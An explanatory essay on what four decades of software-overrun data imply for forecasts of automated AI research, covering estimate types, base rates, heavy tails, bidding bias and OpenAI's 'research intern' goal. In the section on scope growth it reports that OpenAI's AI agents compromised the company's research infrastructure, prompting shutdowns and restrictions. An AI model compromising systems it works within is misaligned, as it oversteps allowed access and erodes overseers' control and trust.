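# What the software effort estimation record implies for forecasts of automated AI research

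## Software estimates, AI forecasts and why they are compared

Software effort estimation means predicting how much work a software project will take. Companies use these predictions to bid for contracts, set budgets and assign staff, and researchers have spent more than forty years comparing them with the work the projects actually took. Forecasts of automated AI research are much newer. They predict when AI systems will be able to do the jobs of the engineers and scientists who now build AI, and they give either a single date or probabilities over a range of dates. Forecasters have very few settled cases to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. The software record is much longer, and it covers a kind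 of work that AI companies do every day.

### What a software estimate is

Estimators measure effort in person-hours or person-months, where a person-month is one person's work for a month. Most estimates come from expert judgment. A developer or project manager reads the requirements and estimates the effort from experience, often by splitting the job into parts (decomposition), estimating each part and adding up the results. Formal models, which calculate effort from measurable features such as the size of the program, are less common in practice than their prominence in textbooks would suggest.

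Overrun is the actual figure minus the estimate, divided by the estimate. If a team expects a project to take 10 person-months and it uses 13, the overrun is (13 − 10) / 10, or 30%. The average overrun in the software record is about a third.

Schedule, the calendar time from start to finish, is a separate quantity. Three people can do 12 person-months of work in four months if the work divides evenly. If the company moves one of them elsewhere on the first day, the other two need six months. The schedule then overruns by 50% even though the effort estimate was exactly right. The distinction matters more in AI forecasts because many fast copies of an AI system could do the same work in much less calendar time.

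Neither measure counts work that a team quietly drops. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, describe a project on which one of them was the architect. It involved about 40 people, changes to five live systems and a fixed deadline. Changes to one system ran two weeks late and delayed everything else. The team cut its testing and delivered every function on time and on budget, so a survey would have recorded almost no error.

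The word "estimate" is also ambiguous. Suppose a contractor thinks a job will most likely take 100 person-days, budgets 115 to be safe, and bids a price equivalent to 90 to compete with a rival. The job takes 110, which is 10% over the most likely figure, 4% under the budget and 22% over the bid.

Grimstad and colleagues found the same problem in real data. For two years they logged projects at a Norwegian software company and asked for estimates of most likely effort. Most of the answers instead gave something else, typically most likely effort plus a risk buffer, and sometimes a figure derived from the price. Projects with true estimates of most likely effort overran them by 11% on average, while projects with buffered estimates used 8% less effort than estimated. With the buffers removed, the latter projects overran by about 10% too. Changes in scope also distorted the figures. One project's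 overrun fell from 50% to 10% after an adjustment for added functions.

Confusion about which kind of estimate is meant can spread to the press and parliament. An earlier survey by the same group had found that government projects overran their most likely effort by more than private ones did. Norway's largest morning newspaper reported yearly overruns of 6 billion kroner, and some members of parliament took the results as evidence of wasted public money, although the survey had not examined budgets. Even among 23 research papers on estimation accuracy that Grimstad and colleagues reviewed, only two made it satisfactorily clear which kind of estimate they meant. A published average overrun may therefore mix several kinds of estimate, which can raise or lower the average, because budgets include a buffer and bids may be set below the most likely effort.

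### The planning fallacy and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have considerable experience of similar plans running late. Their examples were scientists, writers, and engineers estimating how long power station repairs will take. They wrote that wishful thinking explains part of the error, but that people often make it even when they are penalized for underestimating.

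In their explanation, a planner studies the parts of the job at hand and pays little attention to how similar jobs turned out. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. If ten independent problems each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Planners who add an allowance for delays seldom add enough, because they stay too close to their original estimate.

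Kahneman and Tversky called this way of forecasting the "internal approach". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the later term, the inside view, and describes it as anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores how this particular plan might fail and estimates from how long such projects usually take. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to compare, and the choice is rarely obvious. For a new book, the class could be all books by the same author, all books on the same topic, or all hard-cover novels. A broader class gives more reliable statistics, but its cases are less similar to the one being forecast.

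Kahneman and Tversky recommended combining the outside and inside views by choosing a figure between the class average and the forecaster's own impression of the case. The less predictable such outcomes are, the closer the figure should be to the average. They also accepted that some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukemia would be found, have almost no useful past cases. The question of when AI will automate AI research looks rather similar.

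### What AI forecasters are predicting

AI research and development involves more than programming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging code), running them, and analysing the results. Forecasters have set separate milestones for coding and for the whole process.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the timing model behind a scenario called AI 2027, uses the superhuman coder as its coding milestone. An AI company reaches it when 5% of the company's computing budget could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A lab with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, each doing in one hour what takes its best engineer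 30. The definition does not include deciding which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor to that forecast, uses a somewhat weaker milestone, the automated coder, which could replace a project's entire coding staff.

A superhuman AI researcher can decide what to try as well as write the code. If a training run stalls, for example, it can judge which remedies deserve the computing time, whereas a superhuman coder can implement any remedy its managers pick. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

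The forecasts of these milestones use three measurements. The first is time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's December 2025 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a professional about that long. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled roughly every seven months.

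Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work that researchers get done. With an uplift of 2, ten researchers do the work of twenty. Pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve relative to a stated earlier period. It usually increases less than uplift, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra labour does not supply. As a rough illustration, Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up progress in algorithms by only 15%. A headline such as "AI doubles research speed" could refer to either measure, and the two have very different consequences.

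An estimate of pace also means little without its baseline. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at about 65% of the rapid pace that the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The baselines differ, so the two figures do not conflict.

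### Target dates, sums of steps and trends

Dates for AI milestones can be as ambiguous as software estimates. In April 2025, all of Lifland and Jurkovic's model-based forecasts put 2027 among the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but Lifland's overall median, the date with even odds on either side, was 2030. Anyone who read "2027" as the median made the same mistake as the Norwegian newspaper. How the forecaster arrived at the date also matters, because a lab's target, a sum of estimated steps and an extended trend go wrong in different ways.

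Among AI forecasts, a lab's target date is the closest equivalent to a project schedule. Chan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Someone who directs the work and raises money on its prospects may have reasons to name a date other than the most likely one, as a contractor does when bidding. Sarma and colleagues see a circularity here, since the firms that invest the most are often the ones with the most aggressive timelines. A forecaster who wants to correct a target date needs to establish whether it is a hope, a commitment or a median estimate before checking how similar announcements turned out.

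Other forecasters add up the time needed for separate steps. In one of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic start from the point when AI reaches top scores on a set of research-engineering tests. They list the abilities AI would still lack, estimate how many months each would take, and add up the months. For example, Lifland allowed three months for learning to handle large and complex codebases. Software estimators use the same approach, called decomposition, and the forecast needs the same checks as their estimates, namely whether the list is complete and whether each figure is realistic.

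Extending a trend requires no list at all. The forecaster picks a current level, a required level and a doubling time, and the time remaining is

doubling time × log₂(required level / current level).

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method works on this principle. They started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours. That is a thousandfold increase, which takes ten doublings and, at a constant rate, 45 months. Lifland's central guess was ten working years, which takes a little over sixteen doublings and about 73 months. Both also gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in that case Jurkovic's ten doublings need only 29 months. (Their full simulation makes further adjustments.)

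The large errors in such a forecast come from misjudging the required level, the doubling time and its changes, and how well the tests measure ability. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so a breakthrough or a plateau would also make the forecast wrong. These problems also apply to forecasts that extend a trend in some other quantity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extend the growth of coding uplift, partly because they find it easier to say how much uplift full automation of coding would bring than what time horizon it would need.

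### The argument for the comparison and the main objection

The argument for using the software record is that AI research is largely software work. Chan and colleagues call software engineering a key component of it, and much of the remainder, such as running experiments and finding out why they failed, also happens in code. Forecasters often describe automating AI research as a list of gaps to close, which is how a software team describes a project. Past projects may also be informative even though AI research has never been automated before. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects in different technologies may be hard to compare by cost but easy to compare by percentage overrun, because the factors that make plans unrealistic are common to many kinds of project. Forecasters can therefore look up how far plans for difficult technical work tend to slip.

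However, a forecaster who extends a trend, unlike someone planning a project, has no task list that could be incomplete. The growth of time horizons since 2019 already reflects any failed training runs, late hardware and dead ends at the labs, so adding a third to the forecast for overruns would count those delays twice. The planning fallacy may not apply either, because it concerns people's predictions about their own tasks. Observers tend to overestimate how long someone else will take. Many AI forecasters are observers, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that AI was speeding up progress by more than was likely under their own models.

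Trend forecasters still have to estimate how far the trend must go. Lifland's ten-year requirement applied to METR's test tasks and METR's way of timing people on them. *Timelines Forecast* put the corresponding figure at six months for real work, timed against the best engineers with strong incentives. The twentyfold difference is a judgment, not derived from the trend, about how far success on the tests falls short of success on the job.

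## Finding the base rate of software overruns

A base rate is the frequency or average of an outcome across a reference class. The usual base rate for software is an average overrun of about a third, which comes from a handful of surveys, most of them old. Larger datasets give a rather different result for the typical project.

### Where "about a third" comes from

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) covers ten surveys from six Western countries, published between 1984 and 2002. The surveys ranged in size from 36 respondents in South Africa to 598 in the Netherlands. Moløkken and Jørgensen concluded that 60 to 80% of projects exceed their planned effort or schedule, and that the average effort or cost overrun is probably 30 to 40%.

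Only three of the ten surveys gave an average overrun, apart from one commercial survey with a much higher figure. The oldest, from 1984, covered 72 projects at 23 large American organisations and found an average overrun of 34%. A 1988 survey of 191 American professionals and a 1992 Canadian survey with 89 responses both found 33%. None of the ten used a random sample. Reported response rates ranged from 23% to 51%, and many respondents were managers describing their own projects.

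The close agreement between the three averages is partly accidental. The 34% is a median, and *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists the same survey's mean cost overrun as 67% and its mean effort overrun as 36%. The Canadian researchers calculated their 33% with a formula that ignores the direction of the error, according to *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004). A project that came in 20% under its estimate therefore counted the same as one that went 20% over, so if any projects came in under their estimates, the true average overrun was below 33%.

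Moløkken-Østvold (the Moløkken of the 2003 review) also ran a survey in Norway that avoided several of these faults. The team interviewed managers at 18 companies about 52 recent projects and used recorded hours instead of recollections. They compared actual effort with the most likely effort the company had estimated when it decided to go ahead. Eight projects lacked usable data and the companies had abandoned two others, which left 42. Of these, 76% took more effort than estimated and 19% took less. The mean effort overrun was 41% and the median 21%. Schedule overruns were smaller, with a mean of 25% and a median of 9%.

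The 41% figure is, if anything, slightly low, because the survey divided each error by the smaller of the estimate and the actual figure, which exaggerates underruns. A job estimated at 188 hours and finished in 100 counted as an 88% underrun, although by the usual definition it is 47%. Senior managers at the same companies believed their projects overran by only about 16% on average, so managers' impressions are a poor substitute for records.

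Ten years later, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) put the average overrun at about 30% and reported little change since the 1980s.

### The Standish Group's 189%

The commercial survey was the 1994 CHAOS report by the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its best-known result is an average cost overrun of 189%, though some writers give it as 89%. The discrepancy comes from confusing a project's total cost with its overrun. If a project estimated at $100,000 ends up costing $189,000, its total cost is 189% of the estimate and its overrun is 89%. With a 189% overrun, the same project would cost $289,000.

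Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found both descriptions in the Standish Group's own publications, along with a third in which the 189% also covered cancelled projects. Of the 50 web documents they checked that quoted the result, half described it as a 189% overrun, and the other half as 189% of the original estimate or an 89% overrun. They recalculated the average from the report's own breakdown of overruns by size and got a figure close to 89%, so the Standish Group may have misread its own result.

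Even 89% is far above the figures from the other surveys of the period. Part of the gap is because the average excludes successful projects, but these were only 16% of the sample. If they were counted as zero overruns and averaged with the 53% of projects that finished late, over budget or incomplete, the average would still be about 68%.

The choice of projects is a more likely explanation. The Standish Group said it had asked a sample of IT executives "to share failure stories". Its questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how the firm had selected its projects, it replied that revealing this would be like giving away its business.

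Later CHAOS reports gave average overruns of 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998, 45% for 2000 and 43% for 2002. Jørgensen thinks the figures fell because the Standish Group began to select more representative projects, not because the software industry cut its average overrun by three quarters in the eight years to 2002. After adjustment for the missing successful projects, the last two figures are close to the 30% in other surveys.

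Jørgensen and Moløkken could not prove the 1994 number wrong, because the Standish Group would not release the details. But the number is unsuitable as a base rate in either form, because the group has neither defined it consistently nor explained how it chose the sample. One project review has already used it to excuse an overrun of 146%, on the grounds that the industry average was 189%.

### Why the average misleads

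Suppose a company estimates ten projects at 100 person-days each, and they take 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 110, 115, 120, 135 and 350 person-days. Seven of the ten overrun, and the mean overrun is 33%, much as in the surveys. The median overrun is only 10%. Without the last project, the mean would be 9%. If the last project had taken 700 person-days, the mean would be 68% and the median still 10%.

A company paying for all ten projects needs the mean overrun, because it will use 1,330 person-days in total. Someone who wants an even-odds estimate for the next project needs the median. Adding a third to every estimate would make it too high for eight of the ten projects and far too low for the last. AI forecasters usually publish a median date, so the median overrun is the natural comparison.

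Real projects show the same pattern. In the Dutch survey, 70% of projects went over budget, but only 28% of all projects did so by 10% or more. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects, mostly at American public agencies. One project in six was a "black swan", with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the average, more than the full 27, so the rest must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

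Flyvbjerg and Budzier later worked with others on the 2022 paper's larger dataset, which holds 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US federal agencies and half from companies. Among the 4,677 projects with cost data, the mean cost overrun was 80% and the median was zero. Underruns were about as common as overruns, which contradicts the surveys. This may be because the estimates were negotiated budgets that sometimes included a reserve, whereas the Norwegian team had asked for the most likely effort. The mean is sensitive to single cases. The worst overrun, on a small workflow system that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, adds about six percentage points to the mean.

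Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. In the dataset, 495 projects, about one in ten, cost more than twice their estimate. Within that group, the fitted probability that a project costs more than x times its estimate is

(x / 2)^(−1.3).

Under this formula, a project that has already reached twice its estimated cost has a 41% chance of reaching four times the estimate and a 5% chance of reaching twenty times. More real projects exceeded ten times their estimate than even this formula predicts.

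The exponent also determines whether an average is worth calculating. If it is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, and a sample's average does not stabilize as the sample grows, because new extreme cases are likely to pull it up again. In the 2022 data, the exponent fell below 1 in part of the upper tail. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had an exponent that low overall.

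A newsletter summary of that study by Percival gives the exponent as 0.92. It also reports that about 41% of 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects. The 18% of IT projects that overran by more than half had an average overrun of 453%. IT projects go over budget less often than most other kinds of project, but their overruns are much larger.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns have a heavy tail because trouble in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each, let one component overrun, and passed the overrun along the connections. The results had a similar heavy tail. But they had given one component 25 connections and another 75 from the start, so the simulation only shows that this mechanism could produce such a tail.

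Schedule overruns have a thinner tail than cost overruns, which matters for forecasting dates. The 2022 paper fitted the same kind of curve to 158 projects with effort data and 962 with schedule data. Once a project's ratio of actual to estimate has reached a given level in the tail, the chance that it ends up at more than double that level is about 41% for cost, 33% for effort and 20% for schedule. A company can put more people on a troubled project, which raises its cost more than its duration.

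### Cancelled projects and missing functions

Most of these figures leave out projects that were never finished. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on terminated projects, because organisations seldom record how such projects finally performed, and expected that including them would make the record worse. Of the 44 Norwegian projects with usable data, 2 were never finished.

A cancelled project that delivered nothing has no meaningful percentage overrun, so a mean cannot include it. We can include it in a median by ranking cancelled projects as worse than any finished one. In the ten-project example, the median would still be 10% if the company had cancelled the 350-day project. Similarly, someone forecasting AI progress can give a median date for a milestone while allowing some chance that it is never reached.

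Cutting scope probably did not hide much of the overrun in the Norwegian survey. The managers said they had delivered 106% of the planned functions on average, although nobody asked the users. The losses look larger elsewhere. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, based on research with the University of Oxford, reports that IT projects with budgets above $15 million ran 45% over budget and 7% over time, and delivered 56% less value than predicted.

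Very large underruns may also indicate cut scope. In *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT projects, one group of "starved" projects spent 75% less than budgeted. A project that spends a quarter of its budget probably did not deliver everything planned. If the 2022 dataset contains many such projects, its median overrun of zero makes the budgets look more accurate than they were.

### How the reference class changes the figure

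The choice of reference class affects the mean overrun much more than the median. In the 2022 dataset, enterprise resource planning systems, which handle a company's accounts, orders and stock, had a mean cost overrun of 30% and a median of −10%. Supply chain systems had a mean of 120% and a median of zero. Public-sector projects had a mean of 110% and a median of zero, compared with 40% and −10% for private ones. A few extreme projects could account for most of these differences in the means, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between project types in the shape of the tail.

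Effort overruns also seem to depend on who the customer is. The Norwegian projects for public clients overran by 67% on average, and those for private clients by 21%. Jørgensen reports that underestimation is most common where companies compete on price for a contract, and that in-house development shows no such tendency. In the Norwegian survey, the median overrun was 5% for 11 in-house projects and 35% for 31 projects with outside clients, but with so few projects the difference could be due to chance. AI companies develop their models in-house, so an average drawn mainly from contract work may be too high for them.

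The evidence is mixed on whether larger projects overrun more often. In the Dutch data, 55% of projects of more than 200 person-months overran by more than 10%, about twice the rate for all projects. In the 1984 American survey, overruns were equally likely at every project size.

Development method made a larger difference in Norway. A team using a sequential method finishes the specification, design, programming and testing in that order. A team using a flexible method builds the system in stages and adjusts the plan after each one. In *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns*, Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen divided the 42 Norwegian projects into these two groups. The 19 flexible projects had a mean effort overrun of 24% and a median of 1%, while the 23 sequential projects had a mean of 55% and a median of 60%. The mean schedule overrun was 14% for flexible projects and 34% for sequential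 ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The two groups delivered the same share of planned functions, were of similar size, and revised their estimates about equally often, so none of these factors explains the effort result. But the companies did not assign methods at random, and the flexible projects may have had better clients. Managers of about a fifth of the flexible projects credited good communication with the client for their accuracy, while no manager of a sequential project did. AI research is closer to the flexible group because it consists largely of short experiments whose results shape the next step.

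Overruns on single tasks differ somewhat from those on whole projects. *Monitoring Effort Overruns in Software Maintenance* (Pluutus, 2026) analysed 1,623 completed changes from a five-year maintenance project at the IT services company Netcompany. Developers needed more time than their first estimate on 53% of the changes, less on 31%, and exactly the estimated time on 15%. Most changes that exceeded the estimate in force at the time did so by no more than 25%, but a minority exceeded it by 100% or more.

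The Netcompany records also show how revisions can hide an overrun. The developers updated the estimate at least once for 45% of the changes, and they entered nearly half of the updates after the work had exceeded the old estimate. Only 35% of changes overran the estimate in force at the time. Anyone scoring a repeatedly revised forecast should therefore compare the outcome with the first version as well as the last.

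The older surveys and the 2022 dataset cover projects that finished by 2014, long before AI agents could write most of a program. Agents might shorten the programming without affecting the rare disasters, or they might change both. The older figures don't show which, so anyone who applies them to work by AI agents is assuming that they still hold.

### Choosing a figure

The table sets out the main figures by what the researchers measured. A dash means that no figure is available.

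| Source | Sample | Quantity | Mean overrun | Median overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moløkken and Jørgensen | Surveys, 1984–2002 | Effort or cost | 30–40% | – |
| Moløkken-Østvold | 42 Norwegian projects | Effort | 41% | 21% |
| Moløkken-Østvold | 42 Norwegian projects | Schedule | 25% | 9% |
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 projects, mostly US public sector | Cost | 27% | – |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 projects, 2002–2014 | Cost | 80% | 0% |
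| McKinsey | Projects above $15 million | Cost | 45% | – |
| McKinsey | Projects above $15 million | Schedule | 7% | – |

A mean effort overrun of 30 to 40% is defensible, with a median nearer 20%. The median is based on one small Norwegian survey, and it should be lower for in-house or flexible work.

To adjust a planned date, a forecaster should use the schedule figures, which are smaller. The median schedule overrun was 9% in Norway, and the typical public-sector project in *Overspend?* took 24% longer than planned, so 10 to 25% is a reasonable range for an ordinary delay. The forecaster should then allow separately for a serious delay. About one project in six was a black swan in both the 2011 and the 2013 analyses, and those projects finished 40 to 70% late on average. Adding a third to every planned duration would overstate the ordinary delay and still be too little for most of the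 serious ones.

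## Sorting the causes of overrun by whether they affect AI forecasts

Software overruns are relevant to an AI forecast only if their causes also affect that forecast. Some causes affect anyone who plans their own work, including a lab that announces a date. Others depend on how customers buy software, and an AI company building its own models has no such customer. An outside forecaster who extends a trend shares few of the software estimator's circumstances, but may still be influenced by dates other people publish.

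### Optimism about one's own work

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took about 55, and only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted. When asked how long they would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, they predicted 49 days on average, which was still about a week too short.

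In the same paper, the researchers ran further experiments to find the reason. Participants who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how they would do the task and seldom about how earlier tasks had gone. When the researchers told one group to recall past experience and relate it to the current task, the optimism disappeared. People who predicted when somebody else would finish gave dates that were too late.

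A lab executive who sets a date for the lab's own research is in the same position as the students. Outside forecasters are closer to the observers, but an outsider who lists the abilities AI still lacks and allows some months for each is also making a plan, and can neglect past cases as the students did. The important question is whether the forecaster has checked the date against earlier ones.

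### Anchors and misleading information

An anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself. Jørgensen considers anchors perhaps the strongest influence that misleads estimators. People who know the client's budget or hoped-for hours give estimates too close to those figures without noticing. Loaded wording, such as a request to estimate a "small and simple" project, can also mislead them. Researchers have found no reliable way to undo the effect, so he advises keeping such information from estimators.

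Much of this evidence comes from laboratories. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Grimstad, 2011) describes a field trial in which researchers paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Each company was randomly assigned either the original specification or an altered one. One alteration shortened the text without changing its content. Others mentioned the low effort spent on the old system, a client's unrealistic hopes of a low cost, or a short development period. The alterations affected estimates much less than similar ones had in the laboratory.

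Anchors could affect forecasts by both labs and outsiders. OpenAI's researchers and outside forecasters have known the company's target dates since October 2025. A trend model offers some protection because its data do not depend on anyone's announcement, but the forecaster still has to judge what level of ability automated research requires. An anchor can also make a forecast too late. Someone who first thought automated research was decades away may have adjusted too little when the evidence changed.

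Anchoring therefore gives no reason to push every date back, but it does make agreement among forecasters weaker evidence. Jørgensen notes that averaging estimates improves accuracy if they are independent, and five forecasters who have all read the same company's target are not fully independent.

### Technical staff and inside knowledge

*Expert Estimation of Web-Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, 2005) found that staff with technical skills, such as programmers, gave less realistic project estimates than colleagues in roles such as interaction design. This pattern appeared in both company records and an experiment. One possible reason is that programmers add up the steps of construction, while people who can't do that compare the project with earlier ones. Another is that programmers expect a low estimate to make them look skilled.

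Both reasons could apply to lab researchers and to outside forecasters with a technical background. But lab researchers also have information that outsiders lack. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Jakub Pachocki describes going within about a year from writing all his code by hand, without even autocomplete, to having AI finish, in a weekend, experiments that used to take a week of coding. The programmers in the web study had no comparable information advantage over the designers, so the programmers' optimism is weak grounds for discounting what lab staff report.

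### How the lowest bid produces an overrun

Competition on price can produce overruns even if no bidder is optimistic.

Suppose a job would take any of five companies 100 person-days. They estimate it honestly, with errors in both directions, and bid 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The average bid is right, but the client chooses the lowest. The job takes 100 person-days instead of 80, an overrun of 25%. A different company may win the next job, but the winner will again tend to be one that estimated too low. Economists call this the winner's curse.

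The size of the effect depends on how many companies bid and how much their estimates vary. Suppose a job takes 100 person-days and the estimates follow a bell curve centered on that figure, with a standard deviation of 20 person-days. The lowest bid then averages about 89 person-days with two bidders, 77 with five and 69 with ten. The job overruns those averages by 13%, 30% and 44%. With five bidders, halving the standard deviation reduces the overrun from 30% to 13%.

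With five bidders, selection alone could produce an overrun close to the usual average of about a third. The actual effect is probably smaller, because real clients also consider reputation and experienced bidders add a margin. Selection among bids would help explain why in-house projects show no general tendency to underestimate.

AI companies don't put their own research out to tender, so the original form of this cause doesn't affect their targets or an outsider's model. Something similar could happen inside a lab if managers gave computing time to the teams that promised the quickest results.

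### Whether attention favours the earliest dates

Readers might select among AI forecasts much as clients select among bids. Suppose ten forecasters give median dates that scatter around 2032 with a standard deviation of three years, and 2032 is right. The earliest date will on average be about four and a half years too early, in 2027. If newspapers report only that one, readers get a badly wrong date even though the forecasters as a group have no bias. The scenario AI 2027 shows how this might happen, since its title gives an earlier year than the 2030 median of one of its forecasters.

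But cautious forecasts also attract attention. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research. Its title attracts readers by promising to deflate a popular prediction. If the public hears mainly from the two extremes, it will overestimate how much forecasters disagree, but the average forecast it hears won't necessarily be too early. Predicting an early date is also riskier for a forecaster's reputation, because the prediction can fail within a year or two, while a forecast for 2050 is safe for decades.

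The case for a bias towards early dates therefore rests on an analogy with bidding. The analogy is loose because a client hires one bidder, whereas a reader can consult all ten forecasters. A reader worried about selection can choose a group of forecasters before seeing their dates and take the median. A forecast's fame is a reason to adjust it only if the reader chose the forecast because it was famous.

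### Pressure for early dates, and scope that grows

The best-known study of pressure on estimates is about transport rather than software. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years, which the researchers took as a sign that promoters deliberately understated costs to win approval. But selection could produce much the same pattern. If governments approve the projects that look cheapest, honest estimates with large errors will also lead to overruns.

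Labs may name early dates to attract investors and staff, but they also have reasons for caution, since a missed target is embarrassing and a forecast of very powerful AI may bring regulation. Outside forecasters usually have no product to fund. They may want influence, but that could push them towards either an alarming or a reassuring date.

Scope growth is work that the customer or the team adds after the estimate, as happened on one of the Norwegian projects described earlier. For an AI lab, the added work may be safety measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes such a case. In July the company discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted work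 on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected workloads fell by 59%.

These restrictions delayed some work much more than the rest. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up about 85% of the August decline. An outside forecast of a fixed capability should allow for safety delays only if the trend behind it does not already include similar ones. There is more reason to allow for them when forecasting a release date, because a lab can reach a capability without releasing the model.

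### OpenAI's research intern

Company targets are the AI forecasts most like project plans, and OpenAI announced two in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki said the company planned to have a system by September 2026 with the abilities of a "research intern", which would significantly speed up human research. The second target, an autonomous AI researcher, was for March 2028.

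Sam Altman called both dates goals. In a post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he warned, "We may totally fail at this goal". Neither date was therefore a firm promise, and OpenAI gave no probability of meeting either.

The first announcement was rather vague about what "intern" meant. About six months before the deadline, Pachocki described it as a system to which one could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI defined it as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said it had reached the goal by its own measurements.

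The published evidence shows that researchers used the agents heavily. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts the time an agent runs whether or not the agent produces anything useful.

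Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, counting only tasks with a clear outcome. The rates generally rose from January to July, but in the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI published more figures in November, summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They cover success without human help:

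| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of work that researchers delegated changed, so some of the improvement may have come from their choosing more suitable tasks. In the month after the deadline, agents working without help still failed on about two thirds of tasks that would take a person most of a working day, and a task of "a few days" is several times longer than that.

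OpenAI met the goal on time under its own definition. That definition allows for human direction and requires no particular success rate, so an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task with help would qualify. If the target had been an intern who could usually finish such tasks alone, these figures suggest OpenAI would have missed it. Many human interns would probably miss it too. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the deadline that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

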